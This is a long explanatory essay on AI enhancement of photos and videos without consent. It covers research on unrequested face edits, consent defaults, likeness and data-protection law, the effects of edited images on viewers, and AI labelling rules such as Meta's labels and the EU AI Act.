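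This was a small pilot with 15 synthetic faces and one output per condition, and Ilyosbekov had prepared the test faces with one of the editors being tested. The scores also depend heavily on the task. In *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), edits by a GPT model that received the whole face had an average similarity of 0.39.

In a much larger study, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) evaluated about a million images from six open and closed editors, including an earlier version of Nano Banana. They gave the editors four instructions in a row for each photo, such as adding a new hairstyle and then a hat, and recorded which other features changed. The editors made an average of 25 unrequested edits per 100 instructions. Several changed people's hair colour when asked only for a new style.

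Nearly all the editors made more of these mistakes on men, especially dark-skinned men, and on older people. The evidence on age and skin tone comes from small groups; one of the two datasets has only eight older celebrities. The count covers only changes to hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position. It excludes changes such as whitened teeth or removed wrinkles, so the total number of unrequested changes was probably higher.

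The editors in these studies all received specific instructions. A plain request to "enhance this photo", which is closer to what platforms do automatically, is harder to audit because it doesn't specify which changes are unwanted. *Instruction-based Image Editing* describes portrait enhancement as particularly prone to over-editing, but there are still no good measurements of how commercial editors respond to such a request.

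In the closest test, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photos of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and used the much more loaded instruction "make this person normal". Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences at first, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini then refused to edit a second photo. The results show which features three of the tools treated as abnormal, but the changes were not drift because the prompt asked for a changed face.

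Tech Times UK also reports that Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare genetic skin condition, found a photo of herself in a workplace newsletter with smooth skin on her face and no redness or hard skin on her hands. Her colleagues had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. Canva, whose software was involved, said that it does not automatically retouch photos and was looking into the incident.

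## Whose consent an edit needs

AI tools can change a face that nobody asked them to change, and platforms sometimes run them on files whose uploaders never asked for an edit at all. A platform could defend this with a short argument:

1. By posting a file, the uploader authorises the processing that the platform needs to do to show it.
2. Enhancement is processing of that kind.
3. So the platform needs no further consent to enhance the file.

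A video platform has to make smaller copies of a 4K file for viewers who can't stream the original, such as someone on a train, and asking permission for each copy would waste everybody's time. The argument for enhancing videos without permission depends on whether enhancement is the same sort of processing as making those copies.

### Compression has the original as its target

Engineers judge a compression method by how much error it adds at a given file size. The error shrinks as the file gets larger, and a platform with unlimited bandwidth could stop compressing and show exactly what the uploader posted. Enhancement is designed to produce a picture that the uploader never supplied. If a program sharpens a musician's hair, extra bandwidth won't bring the result closer to his file, because the sharpening is meant to change the picture.

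Platforms can also show a video without enhancing it. YouTube, for example, doesn't enhance every video and lets creators opt out.

Some processing falls in between. When a video has 480 rows of pixels and the screen has 1,080, something has to fill the extra rows. A filter that removes the blocky patterns left by the platform's own compression is also meant to restore the uploaded file. The platform's argument applies to these cases, as long as the method adds no more than the job requires. It doesn't apply to removing grain that was in the upload, or to smoothing skin.

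### What the licence permits

A platform could rely on its contract instead of arguing about what it needs to do. Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), uploaders keep ownership of their videos but give the company a worldwide licence to use them, including the right to "prepare derivative works". That right probably covers a sharpened copy. Koskie thinks YouTube's changes to Shorts were likely within its legal rights.

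But the licence is little evidence of what uploaders had in mind. *Clause 24*, a commentary from Columbia Law School's Kernochan Center, examines an older version that already mentions derivative works and still calls the service the "YouTube Website". Someone who accepted that wording in the site's early years was not thinking about AI enhancement.

Another problem with treating the licence as consent to every derivative work is that YouTube could then give a creator a different haircut without asking. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the licence does not distinguish changing a haircut from the sharpening.

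Two other clauses in the terms are relevant to unrequested edits. YouTube promises reasonable advance notice of material changes that "negatively impact" people's use of the service. It gave creators no notice before the Shorts experiment, perhaps because it considered the change an improvement. Uploaders also agree to cover YouTube's costs if someone claims that the uploader's content damaged a third party. Read literally, this clause could cover a complaint from a friend whose face YouTube's software had changed, although the uploader could reply that YouTube caused the damage.

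### The comparison with phone cameras

YouTube's best reply, made in its statement about Shorts, is that phones process video in much the same way. This seems a fair description of the technique, and few phone owners feel that anyone has violated their consent.

Phone owners see how a picture came out before they post it, and by posting it they accept the result, even if they don't understand the processing. YouTube, however, changed clips that, as TechRadar points out, creators had already approved.

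Koskie recalls that in 2018, people found that new iPhones were smoothing their skin through a feature called Smart HDR. Apple later described this as a bug and reversed it. The owners hadn't agreed to the smoothing either, but they could see the result on the screen and delete the photo. The Shorts creators had no chance to see the edits and delete their clips before the public saw them.

Seeing the result is an imperfect safeguard, because a phone owner may accept a change she would have refused if she had seen both versions. A YouTube creator can get a similar preview by uploading a clip as unlisted. But she then has to catch the platform's mistakes herself, and her check won't cover new changes if the platform processes the video again a year later.

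### Forms of permission

Platforms can get an uploader's permission in at least five ways, which differ in how much she knows when she gives it.

| Form | How it works | Does silence count as yes? | What the uploader knows | How she can stop a bad edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | She accepts general conditions once | Yes | That the platform may change files somehow | Delete the file or leave |
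| Notice | The platform tells her about the edit | Yes | What kind of edit to expect | Withhold or delete the file |
| Opt-out | The platform edits unless she turns the feature off | Yes | What kind of edit to expect, if she finds the setting | Turn it off, ideally before uploading |
| Opt-in | The platform edits only after she turns the feature on | No | What kind of edit to expect | Leave it off |
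| Approval of each result | She sees the edited file and accepts or rejects it | No | Exactly how the picture will look | Reject it before anyone else sees it |

Tinder's Photo Enhance was opt-out for individual photos, although Tinder tells users that they are "ultimately responsible" for what they upload. Holding users responsible would be reasonable if the tool required their approval before editing, but Jeni Rubin was responsible for a change to her teeth that she had not chosen.

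Even opting in doesn't establish consent to every edit, because a person who turns on "improve my photos" has agreed only to that description. If the software then changes her nose, she can fairly say she didn't agree to that.

### Why opt-out and opt-in give different results

Creator Handbook reports that digital rights experts and some creators want platforms either to get approval for edits or to let people opt out. These two policies lead to very different numbers of edited files.

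The most dramatic evidence comes from cookie notices, which ask website visitors to accept tracking. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested several designs on a German shopping site. Some visitors saw a list of tracking categories with every box already ticked, and others saw the same list with empty boxes. When the boxes were ticked, 83.55 percent of the 1,380 people who responded accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, only two of 1,239 did (0.16 percent). Data from Cookiebot, which runs such notices on about 2,000 sites, showed a similar gap, 98.84 percent against 5.59 percent.

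These people can't have had such different views about tracking. Many probably had no view and just wanted to read the page. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them.

Photo enhancement may show a smaller gap between opt-out and opt-in, since a sharper picture offers people something and a tracking cookie mostly doesn't. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives a broader estimate, combining 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. On average, opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations compared with opt-in (d = 0.68), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. With a gap of that size, a platform with a million uploaders would edit the files of about 270,000 more people under opt-out than under opt-in, although their wishes are the same.

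The 58 results behind the average varied a lot, with 46 clearly positive, ten showing no clear effect and two going the other way. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) warns that an average over such different studies doesn't predict the effect of any particular intervention. Still, there are reasons to expect a fairly large effect here. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better in consumer choices, and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. A platform that puts the enhanced photo in place and calls it a suggestion encourages people to see it in both ways.

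The number of steps matters too. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the usual design tricks to favour privacy. Making refusal the default multiplied the odds of agreement by 0.47, and making agreement more laborious multiplied them by 0.38. If 60 in 100 people would otherwise agree, about 41 would agree in the first case and 36 in the second. Creators can reach YouTube's opt-out only on a computer, which puts the extra work on those who want to refuse.

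Because defaults have this much influence, a low opt-in rate would not prove that people dislike enhancement. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82 percent agreed to donate under opt-out, 42 percent under opt-in, and 79 percent when they had to choose with neither answer preselected. Many of those who "refused" under opt-in apparently just left the form unchanged. Later studies have found smaller and less consistent default effects, but asking people directly remains the best way to learn what they want.

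### When the edited face belongs to someone else

All five forms of permission go to the uploader. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large set of images scraped from the web, distinguishes the person in a picture from its copyright holder and its uploader. At the family reunion, the woman took the photo and posted it, so she is both copyright holder and uploader, while her brothers only appear in it.

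Google presents group-photo editing from the point of view of the person editing. Onyeukwu's *How Best Take makes your group photos better* (2024) lists a brother with closed eyes and a frowning mother among the things that spoil a family picture. In its illustration, the person holding the photo chooses everyone's face. In *Perfect Group Photos, Sorted* (2026), Google promises that the automatic version will produce a picture "where everyone looks their best".

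A brother who blinked in a photo would almost certainly agree to have his eyes opened, so his sister can safely assume his consent. A frown is different because he may have meant it. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) gives the example of one person who stops smiling while the rest of the group laughs at a joke about them. If the phone puts the smile back, that person appears to have enjoyed the joke.

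Even a well-meaning uploader is not a good judge of such cases. In interviews for *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), people who edited personal photos with generative AI compared the results more with how they remembered the moment feeling than with what the camera had recorded. The sister may remember the afternoon as happy when her brother does not. The same study suggests that people recognize the danger when an edit involves a face. Nine participants, a majority, treated faces as off limits, and edits to faces got the worst ratings of any category. However, two participants liked generated expressions that closely matched their own.

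When someone uploads a photo she took of a friend, a workable rule is that her permission is enough if the edit leaves him looking as he did when she took it. He may still object to her posting the photo, but removing noise gives him no new reason to. Her permission is not enough if the edit changes his features or expression in a way he might plausibly refuse. The audience also matters, since a composite that can do little harm on a grandmother's wall might be harmful in an advertisement. Kate Winslet had posed for British *GQ* in 2003, but Koskie recounts that she was angry when the magazine narrowed her waist on the cover without asking her.

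Collecting signatures from everyone in a party photo before posting it is impractical. Software could try to settle consent automatically, but *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025) warns that pooling people's preferences indiscriminately violates some people's privacy. The paper treats everyone in a group picture as a co-owner whose wishes may differ from the uploader's. A majority vote would be especially unfair for face edits, because three friends whose faces stayed the same could outvote the one whose face changed.

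A platform also can't easily ask the person shown for consent. To notify the older brother, it would have to work out who he is, probably with face recognition, which many people would find more intrusive than the edit. It is simpler for the tool to leave other people's expressions alone unless the uploader asks for a change, and then to remind her that the face isn't hers.

For commercial uses, a stricter system makes sense. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) includes a test policy that lets an image platform use a real person's likeness only if that person's authorisation covers the stated purpose when the request is made. In one test record, a person agreed on 1 October but withdrew on 10 November, before a marketing team's request on 20 November. Another record contains no licence, only a note from the requester that "She told us verbally that it is fine." An uploader who clicks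 "accept" on an edit that changes a friend's smile gives the platform much the same secondhand assurance.

Viewers may also edit the people in their feeds. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) studied software that edits pictures to change their emotional effect on the viewer. The researchers want users to start such edits themselves and be able to reverse them. They acknowledge that the people in the pictures, including friends and family, have not consented, and they call protecting those people an open problem.

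### The photographer's right of integrity

Legally, these claims belong to different people. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to a distortion or other modification of their work that would harm their honour or reputation. This is a moral right, which authors keep even after they sell the copyright. A licence to make derivative works therefore doesn't necessarily permit such a change, and YouTube's terms don't mention moral rights.

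In 1991, France's highest civil court allowed the heirs of the director John Huston to invoke his moral rights against a French channel's broadcast of a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*, even though the studio owned the copyright under US law. Huston had chosen black and white, much as the YouTuber Mr. Bravo chose the VHS grain in his videos. If a platform cleaned up a creator's footage, the creator could make a similar argument in France.

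The argument is weaker elsewhere. Many edits annoy an author without harming anyone's reputation. US federal law gives a right of integrity only for a narrow class of visual art, which includes some signed exhibition photographs but excludes video. The right also belongs to the author, so at the reunion it would protect the sister's photograph but not her brother's likeness.

### New likeness laws

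Cyprus passed a law in March 2026 that protects the person shown. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*, nobody may make a deepfake imitation of someone's physical characteristics or voice available to the public without that person's express consent. The protection continues for fifty years after the person's death and has exceptions for satire, parody and criticism.

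Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that Denmark's government introduced a similar bill on 8 October 2026. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) says that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it could take effect at the turn of the year. Someone had turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. The earlier Danish draft covered, in Stoneslaw's wording, "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's physical characteristics. The European Parliament briefing EPRS (2026) notes that the Danish rules would apply only on Danish territory, where large platforms would block the content.

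An uploader's silence or a general licence would not count as express consent. But these laws target imitations, and a sharpened photo of a real person isn't obviously one. The reunion composite is more likely to qualify. Cyprus takes its definition of a deepfake from the EU's AI Act, and *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* argues that a group photo with a swapped face may well fit that definition. If a Cypriot court agreed, the sister might need her brother's express consent to post the picture. But the court could also decide that using his own smile from another frame isn't imitation.

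The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, whom Wolters Kluwer quotes, fears that treating likeness as a kind of intellectual property makes deepfakes "a new licensing opportunity". The Cypriot law doesn't specify whether people can license or transfer the right. If they can, a platform might add a likeness licence to its terms of service, and users would again give permission without reading the terms. Such a licence could not bind people in the picture who never joined the platform.

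In the United States, likeness rights come mainly from state laws, many of which focus on commercial uses such as advertising. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but it would not cover an edit that only changed someone's smile in an ordinary photo.

### Consent and accuracy under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, can cover an edited photo if someone in it is identifiable. Valid consent requires "a clear affirmative act", as Utz and colleagues explain, and it must be free, informed and specific to a purpose. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the lottery company Planet49 that a pre-ticked box does not qualify. An opt-out setting therefore can't produce valid consent under the GDPR.

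But a company may not need consent, because the law offers five other grounds for processing personal data. One is that the processing is necessary for a contract with the person concerned. In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the court interpreted "necessary" as objectively indispensable to the service, which would be hard to show for an enhancement that users can switch off. The older brother has no contract about his sister's photo anyway. A company could instead claim a legitimate interest in better pictures. It would then have to weigh that interest against his, and he could object if he knew about the edit.

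The sister may be exempt if she shares the photo only with her family, since the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. That exemption does not cover the platform.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose of the processing, and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A dating profile exists partly to show what someone looks like, so a photo with the wrong teeth is a fairly clear error. The rule is harder to apply to a music clip, where nobody relies on the exact texture of the guitarist's skin. A correction also comes only after people have seen the photo. Wolters Kluwer explains that a person claiming compensation must prove actual damage and show that the breach caused it. Someone who lost matches because their photo showed a swollen eyelid would struggle to prove either.

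### The case for enhancing by default

People with poor equipment have the most to gain from automatic enhancement. A teenager with a cheap phone competes for viewers with people who own studio lights. Koskie cites a 2021 study of 7.6 million Flickr photos in which filtered pictures were more likely to get views and engagement. That teenager may never open the advanced settings, so an opt-in could mainly serve people who already know how to edit video. Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025) also describes a system that handles too many videos for case-by-case requests.

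Slow connections are another reason. A 480p widescreen frame has about 410,000 pixels and a 1080p frame about 2.07 million, so a platform can send a fifth of the pixels and let the viewer's phone fill in the rest. Some viewers also need processing to follow a video at all. YouTube's Voice boost makes speech easier to hear over background noise, and YouTube lets viewers' accessibility settings override a creator's choice in some cases. That seems right, because a creator has no good claim to stop a person with hearing loss from making the dialogue clearer on their own device.

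These benefits justify some edits, but not a general permission to edit. A viewer's consent is enough for an enhancement they turn on for their own playback, as long as the uploaded file stays intact and the software doesn't redraw anyone's face. When a platform changes what everyone sees, it should ask the uploader once, before the first affected upload and with neither answer preselected. If people respond as they did to the organ-donation question, most uploaders who would leave a default edit on will also say yes when asked. The setting should be in the app where people upload and should also cover their old videos.

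Before applying an edit that could change a face, a tool should show the result beside the original and get approval. If the face belongs to someone other than the uploader, the tool should not change it by default, even if the picture would look better. A platform that can't reliably distinguish sharpening a mouth from generating new teeth should require approval for both.

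## What viewers should be told

Viewers usually don't know that a picture has been edited, even when the uploader approved the edit. Two experiments suggest that undisclosed edits can change what viewers believe about a person or an event, although both used much stronger edits than ordinary sharpening and noise removal.

### How a beauty filter changes a stranger's judgement

In *What is beautiful is still good* (2024), Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues applied a popular beauty filter to photos of 462 people. They had 2,748 participants each rate ten faces from 1 to 7 on qualities including attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. Nobody rated the same person both with and without the filter, and the researchers did not tell participants that half the pictures were filtered.

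The filter raised the average attractiveness rating from 3.57 to 5.01. The median rating rose for 96 percent of the people in the photos and fell for none. The same people also seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect.

In the paper's fitted lines, predicted intelligence is 3.18 + 0.30 × attractiveness for the original photos and 4.11 + 0.12 × attractiveness for the filtered ones. At the average attractiveness of each set, predicted intelligence rises from 4.25 before the filter to 4.71 after it, a gain of almost half a point. The same calculation gives gains of about 0.3 points for trustworthiness and about three quarters of a point each for sociability and happiness.

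Looks also mattered less among the filtered faces. An extra point of attractiveness went with 0.30 more points of perceived intelligence in the original photos but only 0.12 in the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues therefore suggest that filters could reduce the halo effect. This seems right if everyone uses the same filter. But Tinder enhanced only the photos its software selected, and a partial rollout like that could give some people an advantage over others who look much the same in person.

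The filter also helped some people more than others. Participants rated women as more attractive than men but less intelligent, and the gap in intelligence ratings grew after filtering. A woman might accept the filter on a dating app but have good reason to refuse it on a job-networking site.

These were ratings of strangers' portraits, so they don't show how many people would choose a different date or job candidate. The filter also reshaped eyes, noses and lips, so a mild clean-up would presumably have a smaller effect. Still, Google's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* lists beauty filters among the edits that YouTube creators don't have to disclose.

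### False memories from edited photos

An edited photo can also change what people remember about a scene they have already seen. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) had 200 participants look through 24 photos for two minutes, then play Pac-Man for two minutes. Participants then saw a second set, which differed between four groups of 50, and answered questions about the originals. For the groups that saw edited pictures, the researchers had altered 12 of the 24 with Adobe's AI tools, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle to a scene.

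| What participants saw second | False memories (out of 12) | Confidence in them (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The same photos again | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AI videos made from the original photos | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Edited photos | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI videos made from the edited photos | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Edited photos produced 1.67 times as many false memories as the originals, and videos of the edited photos 2.05 times as many. The four groups did about equally well on the 12 pictures that the researchers did not edit, so the difference probably came from the edits. Edits to people caused the most errors. In the group that saw videos of edited photos, 45 percent of the answers about those pictures were false memories.

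The researchers told participants to expect "filtered" versions of the pictures and labeled each picture in the second set "AI-enhanced image", but did not tell them what had changed. This general notice did not prevent false memories. It may have reduced them, but there was no comparison group that saw the edited photos without the notice.

The study tested people's memories of other people's pictures after only a few minutes. People may remember their own families better, but they also look at family photos for decades and often keep only one version. The woman who posted the reunion portrait saw her older brother frowning, but after years of looking at the composite she could remember him smiling. Her aunt wasn't there, so she has no memory to distort, but the composite gives her the false belief that he was smiling.

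### What AI labels achieve

Labels are the usual remedy, but most experiments have tested them on text or fully generated pictures, so there is only indirect evidence of how well labels work on a real photo with a changed face.

A label can make people doubt what they see. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of UK adults, in which labelling text as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy. The researchers also wanted to know whether the labels would reduce people's interest in the information or their support for its arguments, but the labels had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy.

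Whether a label discourages sharing seems to depend on what it warns about. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews work by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. But labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, and the warnings were better at discouraging them from sharing it. This makes sense, because someone who shares a picture for a laugh may not care how it was made.

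Not all studies have found even a modest effect on belief. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) mentions an earlier study that found no significant effect of labels on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing. Differences in wording, placement and subject probably explain some of the disagreement.

When a platform puts warnings on only some disputed posts, people find the others more credible, according to research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). This "implied truth effect" persisted even when researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked.

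Höltervennhoff and colleagues found something similar with pictures in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. According to LeeYouk's summary, AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated images. They treated an image's origin as evidence about the claim it illustrated.

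Platforms fail to label much AI-generated content, which is a serious problem for viewers who assume that unlabelled videos are real. Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and LeeYouk reports that only 61 percent of test uploads carrying standard AI signals received a label. Platforms labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts identified in high-risk contexts. A viewer who took every unlabelled video to be real would have accepted about two thirds of those deepfakes.

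People who honestly disclose using AI may lose trust as a result. In 13 experiments, also in LeeYouk's review, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not the disclosure was mandatory. Altay and Gilardi found that readers distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work. If a photographer used AI only to remove a dust spot, a label could therefore lead viewers to think that AI had generated the whole picture.

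The penalty may depend on what else people think they are seeing. Jakesch and colleagues showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles, describing them as written by AI or by a person. The AI description lowered trust only among participants who believed they were looking at a mixture of both, which is also what a social media feed contains.

### Disclaimers on retouched photos

Researchers studied notices on edited photos long before AI labels existed. Campaigners and legislators hoped that if women knew a model's waist had been edited, they would stop comparing themselves with her and feel better about their own bodies.

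In a 2012 Australian experiment, Slater and colleagues found that young women who saw fashion photos with warning labels were less dissatisfied with their bodies than those who saw the same photos without labels. Most later experiments did not find this benefit, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Danthinne and colleagues did not support using disclaimers to protect body image.

More detailed disclaimers sometimes made things worse. Bury and colleagues tracked women's eye movements and found that a notice naming the retouched body parts drew attention to those parts. In a related experiment, Tiggemann and colleagues found that a specific disclaimer increased body dissatisfaction among women especially prone to comparing their appearance with others'.

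Viewers seem to treat a picture as an ideal even when they know it is false. Fardouly and Holland found that idealised Instagram photos harmed young women's body image whether or not the photos carried a disclaimer, though participants thought less of the person who posted a photo with a disclaimer.

This is a good reason not to rely on labels to protect people's feelings, but a weaker reason to stop using labels. Someone choosing a date from a profile photo needs to know whether the teeth have been edited, even if knowing doesn't make her feel better about her own.

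### Meta's yes-or-no label

In May 2024, Meta began labelling pictures "Made with AI", relying partly on signals that other companies' editing tools leave in files. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reports that many Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had altered no more than 1 percent of the final image. Photographers objected that the label made real photos look fake. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which presents Meta's own account, confirms that minor edits triggered the label.

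Meta changed its label's wording to "AI info" in July. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes another change, announced in September, to make the labels better reflect how much AI a creator had used. Meta moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited.

The new wording, "AI info", was fairer to photographers but gave viewers less information. It could mean that someone had removed a dust spot, replaced a face or generated the whole picture. Meta also moved the label for edited pictures into a menu, and so treated editing as less serious than generation, although a real portrait with an altered expression may mislead the subject's friends more than a generated picture of a stranger.

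In September 2026, Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reported that Instagram was still labelling real photos as AI and missing synthetic ones. Better wording on the label would not have fixed these errors. According to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), users said Canva's background remover had triggered the label. The EU's July guidelines list deleting a background among the edits that don't need even a machine-readable mark.

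### Instagram's rules since December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content that creators hadn't labelled. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that the rule covers photorealistic images, photorealistic video and realistic audio that people could reasonably mistake for authentic recordings. Minor AI edits and obvious cartoons are exempt. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule may face wider restrictions.

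Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, describes this as tougher enforcement of an existing requirement. The requirement may be new for still images, though, since Meta stated on a help page in April 2026 that it did not require labels for images.

Creators can regain recommendations by adding the label or by asking Instagram to review a mistake. Instagram also says that labelling a post will not in itself reduce its reach. This gives honest creators some protection, although viewers may still scroll past labelled posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questions whether Meta will enforce the rules effectively, given how much unlabelled AI content it already hosts.

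For authentic media, the effect of the rules depends on what counts as a minor edit. If Instagram judges by the share of the picture that changed, it will exempt replacing someone's teeth as well as removing dust spots. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, creators who use AI tools but still appear as themselves don't need the separate label for AI-generated profiles, so an influencer who reshapes her face in every photo can leave it off. Creators also can't disclose edits that a platform made without telling them.

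### Saying what changed

A label on the reunion portrait could read "AI info" or "Older brother's smile comes from another photo". With the second label, the aunt would know which part of the picture to disregard, and it would be just as useful if the sister had combined the photos by hand. The coding rules in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, likewise treat Photoshop and computer graphics like generative AI, and exclude minor corrections regardless of the tool used.

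LeeYouk built a prototype feed based on a similar idea. Creators name the techniques they used, give a purpose for each and mark the altered areas. They can also attach the source photo. Viewers can read the explanation or have the feed blur the altered areas. The system also runs its own AI detector and shows how honest each creator's past disclosures have been.

Fifteen creators and fifteen viewers tried it with pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. The viewers used the explanations to judge posts and said they had become more aware of partial edits. But they did not always trust a picture when they liked its disclosure. That seems sensible, because a creator can honestly describe a misleading edit. The study shows that people can use such labels, but it had too few participants to show reliably how often they would.

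The reason for an edit also matters. Li and Lu, also in LeeYouk's review, found that people responded better to a generated news picture when told it protected someone's privacy than when told it saved money. They still trusted the publisher somewhat less than one that used a photograph. "Face changed to protect a witness" would therefore be a better label than "AI-generated face", as long as it was true.

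But detail has drawbacks. In another experiment that LeeYouk reviews, readers said they preferred detailed disclosures about AI in news, yet those disclosures reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe. They also led readers to check more sources, so the loss of trust may have been partly healthy caution. Detail may also direct attention to the edited feature. The eye-tracking results on retouched photos suggest that people who read the label "waist narrowed" will look at the waist.

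Word choice can also suggest a motive. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes research in which people took "AI Manipulated" to mean that AI was involved, but took "Manipulated" alone to mean that someone wanted to mislead them. A plain description such as "eyes redirected towards the camera" avoids implying an intent to mislead.

No experiment described here compared a specific label with a general one on the same altered portrait, so the case for specific labels is partly an inference from what general ones leave out. Participants in the memory study knew that AI had "enhanced" the photos, but they could not tell from that whether the bride had smiled in the original.

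### Who must label a deepfake in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes as AI-generated or AI-manipulated, in a way viewers can see or hear. Deployers are people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. Article 50(2) covers machine-readable marks, which viewers can't see.

The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, video or sound recording that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles real people, things or events, and that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". An altered photo of a real person can therefore qualify. According to the European Commission's July guidelines, it does not matter whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone, so a company that tried to preserve faces could still produce deepfakes.

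Viewers must be able to notice the label by the time they first see the content, without special tools or extra steps, so a notice inside a menu would not be enough. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works may use a less intrusive disclosure, unless they are also meant to inform.

The sister probably does not have to label the reunion portrait, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The European Commission applies this exemption even to deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity. She would lose the exemption if she regularly earned money from her posts. The company that made the editing tool may still have to add a machine-readable mark.

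Organisations that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either. If a European broadcaster took an AI-enhanced portrait from the internet, as MS NOW did with Alex Pretti's photo, Article 50(4) would not require it to add a label. The guidelines encourage these organisations to inform their audiences anyway, and other laws or professional codes may require them to.

### When the platform makes the edit

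A platform that runs its own software on people's uploads does more than distribute them. The European Commission defines authority over an AI system as responsibility for deciding to use it and for how it is used. YouTube decided to process Shorts, and Tinder decided to enhance profile photos, so both would probably be deployers if they made the same edits in Europe today. The Commission's guidelines expressly allow a company to be both provider and deployer.

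Whether people would have to label an edited photo or video depends on how the edit affects viewers. In point 116, the Commission says some edits may be too minor to create a deepfake, including noise reduction, colour correction, removing a passer-by, and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". This depends on the context. For instance, removing background details from a news photo may affect its credibility more than the same edit would affect an advertisement's.

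The changes that YouTube confirmed would therefore probably need no label. Tinder's reported errors are different, because people use a dating profile to find out what someone looks like. The Commission, for example, counts an AI-generated product picture as a deepfake if it makes the product seem "more appealing or with improved quality than in real life" and can mislead buyers. By the same reasoning, a profile photo that makes someone's teeth look better than they are could also be a deepfake.

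Tinder may have to tell viewers if it adds the teeth automatically, but if a user adds them with an editing app, the personal exemption may mean that nobody has to, even though the two photos look the same. This difference is defensible because a company that alters thousands of faces can do more harm than one user, but it means viewers have no consistent sign that a photo has been altered.

### Retouching laws and other countries' AI rules

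Israel, France and Norway wrote labelling laws for retouched bodies, while California's and China's rules concern AI.

| Place | Who has the duty | What triggers it | What viewers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4) | Professional users of AI | A deepfake | A visible or audible label |
| Israel, since 2013 | Advertisers | Retouching that makes a model look thinner | A notice covering at least 7 percent of the advertisement |
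| France, since 2017 | Advertisers | Software that makes a model's figure thinner or fuller | The words "Photographie retouchée" |
| Norway, since 2022 | Advertisers and paid influencers | A change to a person's body shape, size or skin | A standard official label |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Makers of AI systems with over a million monthly users | Content that the system generates or alters | A visible label only if the user chooses one |
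| China, since September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users | AI-generated or synthesised content | Visible labels where the public could be confused |

The three retouching laws require a notice based on the type of change, whether a person or an AI model made it. Each law covers only certain changes to bodies in commercial pictures. France's 2017 rule doesn't cover skin or teeth, although a 2023 law extended labelling to influencers' promotional images with altered faces. Norway's rule covers skin and is the closest match to today's automatic smoothing.

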